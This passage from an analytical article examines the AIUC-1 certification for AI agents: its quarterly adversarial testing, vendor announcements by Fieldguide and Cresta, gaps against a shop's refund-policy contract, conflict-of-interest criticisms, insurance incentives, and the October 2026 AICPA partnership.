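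A certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must have the product tested at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failed retest or how long a vendor has to fix the problem. A buyer who relies on the certificate should ask about both and request the latest quarterly results.

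### How much the tests can show

Mindgard says the test library has more than 5,000 hostile scenarios. It explains that this number reflects coverage across categories of attack, not 5,000 different techniques, and that one category can contain many versions of the same attack. If the library held 100 attacks in 50 versions each, with a correlation of 0.3 between versions of the same attack, the 5,000 scenarios would provide about as much information as 320 independent ones, by the design-effect formula.

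Hostile scenarios also can't establish how often ordinary customers get wrong answers.

### A certified product and its announcement

In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting and advisory firms, announced that its Field Agents had received the certificate. It claimed that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding professional work. The certificate supports the narrower claim that outsiders tested the product and reviewed its safeguards, and that AIUC was satisfied with the result. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

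Fieldguide also credited Schellman with conducting the certification. But Schellman (2026) had explained in February that AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and reports on it. Readers who know Schellman's name might think the behavioural tests are more independent than they are.

An accounting firm considering Field Agents would need to know four things that the certificate alone can't supply:

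- **Scope:** which agents, tools and data connections AIUC tested, and whether the firm would use the same ones.
- **Version:** which model and instructions were running at the time, and what has changed since.
- **Threshold:** how many failures AIUC would have tolerated.
- **Failure rate:** how many conversations AIUC ran, how many went wrong and how it chose them.

Sensiba's first audit, for the customer-service platform Cresta, leaves the same questions open. Sensiba's announcement mentions thousands of hostile prompts in AIUC's process, but doesn't give the version of Cresta's product, any results, or whether Cresta received a certificate. Sensiba was announcing its own accreditation, so it had little reason to publish a client's results, but buyers couldn't use the announcement to choose between Cresta and a competitor.

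The version matters because the assistant can change between outside tests. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal approval and to test those changes internally before release, but outside testers may not see the new version for three months. Suppose an update just after a quarterly test made the fictional returns assistant promise wrong refunds in 3% of late-return conversations. If the shop handled 50,000 of these conversations a month, about 4,500 customers could receive a false promise before the next test.

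AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that changes to a model, system prompt, retrieval source or tool should lead to a targeted reassessment. A buyer should ask the vendor whether AIUC retests the certified product after such changes, or whether only the vendor's own staff do.

### Common requirements and the shop's own contract

A standard that many vendors share has a clear advantage over a contract that each client approves for itself. A vendor that expects to fail the tests for hostile inputs can't remove them. The same company tests every certified product against the same list of subjects, so a buyer can assume that someone has checked for leaks of customer data and for hidden instructions, both of which a small shop could easily forget when writing its own contract.

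AIUC-1 certificates allow only a rough comparison between vendors. Some requirements are optional, and the vendor's own list of risks shapes the tests. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so certificates from different quarters may rest on different rules. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements. A buyer can compare what AIUC required of two vendors but can't tell which vendor's assistant did better.

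The shared standard also fits a particular assistant loosely. This is how the shop's four clauses compare with the July 2026 text:

| The shop's clause | Nearest requirement in AIUC-1 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never promises a refund for a late return | Tests for invented facts | The shop's 30-day rule and its limit of 1 in 100 |
| Confirms refunds for valid returns | None | Any test for needless refusals |
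| States the returns rules correctly | Tests for invented facts | The shop's documents and its limit of 2 in 100 |
| Offers a transfer to staff when an order is missing or goods are faulty | Optional alerts that flag risky replies for human review | A requirement to offer the customer a person |

The most serious gap for a shop is the lack of a test for needless refusals, because all six tests check only for things the assistant shouldn't do.

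AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical example, similar to the shop's case, of an agent attempting an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show its permission settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and an independent tester would try to make the agent exceed its authority. This would be a good test of whether the returns assistant can pay out money on day 40. It might miss an assistant that only promises the money, because making a promise requires no tool call.

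The standard has a place for such a clause. It requires quarterly outside tests of additional risks that the organisation defines, so a vendor could list "promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids" as one of them. The shop would still need to agree a limit with the vendor and make sure the tests used its own policy and documents.

### The critics

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, sets out the main criticisms in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", a vendor can choose which of its products to submit. AIUC offered the Financial Stability Board a definition, but even a good definition wouldn't stop a vendor with five agents from certifying only the most reliable one.

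The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" work have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports, and that auditors competing for repeat business could make the same promises about AIUC-1.

He considers the third problem the most consequential. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman's view that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with the credit rating agencies before 2008. AIUC earns more when more vendors obtain certificates, and it controls the tests they must pass.

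AIUC also accredits its own auditors, whereas outside accreditation bodies check the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, added the AIUC-1 certificate to its public registry in June, but it also helped to develop the standard, so its approval is not independent.

AIUC has warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", a risk with any dominant certifier. If AIUC's scenarios miss a kind of failure, every product it certifies may share the fault, and using three certified suppliers would not protect a buyer against it.

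### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since a company that both certified a product and paid for its failures would want its tests to find the faults. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, didn't pay the investors who lost money on their ratings.

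But AIUC doesn't appear to pay the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an intermediary that designs and prices the insurance for a commission, while a licensed insurer such as Beazley issues the policy and is liable for claims. AIUC may earn an extra commission when losses are low.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor pays a $100,000 premium, from which AIUC earns $15,000, plus $5,000 if the year's losses are low. If the certified agent causes an insured loss of $1 million, the insurer pays it and AIUC loses the $5,000. Repeated losses of this kind would cost AIUC much more, because the insurer could raise its prices or end the partnership. The founders' incentive is real, but it is weaker and slower to take effect than their reply suggests. The insurer has a stronger reason than AIUC to check whether the tests work.

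The incentive also covers only some failures. Mindgard describes the insurance as optional after certification, and AIUC can't lose insurance money on a vendor that doesn't buy a policy. Small harms may never lead to claims, even if they are common. A customer wrongly refused a £40 refund, for example, is unlikely to sue. Exclusions could narrow the incentive further. If a policy didn't cover refunds promised in error, AIUC would have no insurance reason to test for them.

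Claims data could eventually settle the argument, if certified agents turned out to cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. The standard dates from 2025, so no policy based on it can have a long record yet. Even if 50 insured agents went a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 6% a year.

The podcast episode *AIUC-1* (GRC Engineer, March 2026), with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo as guests, presents the tie to insurance through Lloyd's of London as a change in incentives. The tie does change incentives, but there is no evidence yet that it makes the certificates stricter.

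### The collaboration with the accountants

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC launched an assurance certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

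The combination gives a buyer both an accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, from SOC 2, and tests of the agent, from AIUC-1. The AICPA's support also gives AIUC-1, a young company's standard, much more credibility with finance and procurement departments.

In an earlier submission to the US government, the AICPA argued for a larger role in AI, saying that assurance by licensed accountants would reduce conflicts of interest and deserve more confidence than self-certification (AICPA, 2025). The argument is fair for the review of documents and controls but weaker for the behavioural tests, because AIUC runs those. The AICPA also has a commercial interest, since its members sell this assurance, and one large accounting firm, KPMG, holds an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI products.

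Oversight of AIUC-1 seems to have changed less than its standing. The AICPA's standards and peer reviews govern SOC 2 work, but on 4 November, two weeks after the launch, Sensiba still called AIUC "the accrediting body" for AIUC-1. AIUC had observed one of Sensiba's audits before granting it full accreditation, which is a sensible check on the auditor but not on AIUC.

The SOC 2 half may also change, because the AICPA is revising its criteria and taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

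The AICPA could answer part of Zeltser's criticism by taking over the accreditation of auditors, at least for accounting firms, whose work it already inspects. The conflict of interest in the tests would remain until someone other than AIUC reran a sample of them and published how often the results matched AIUC's.
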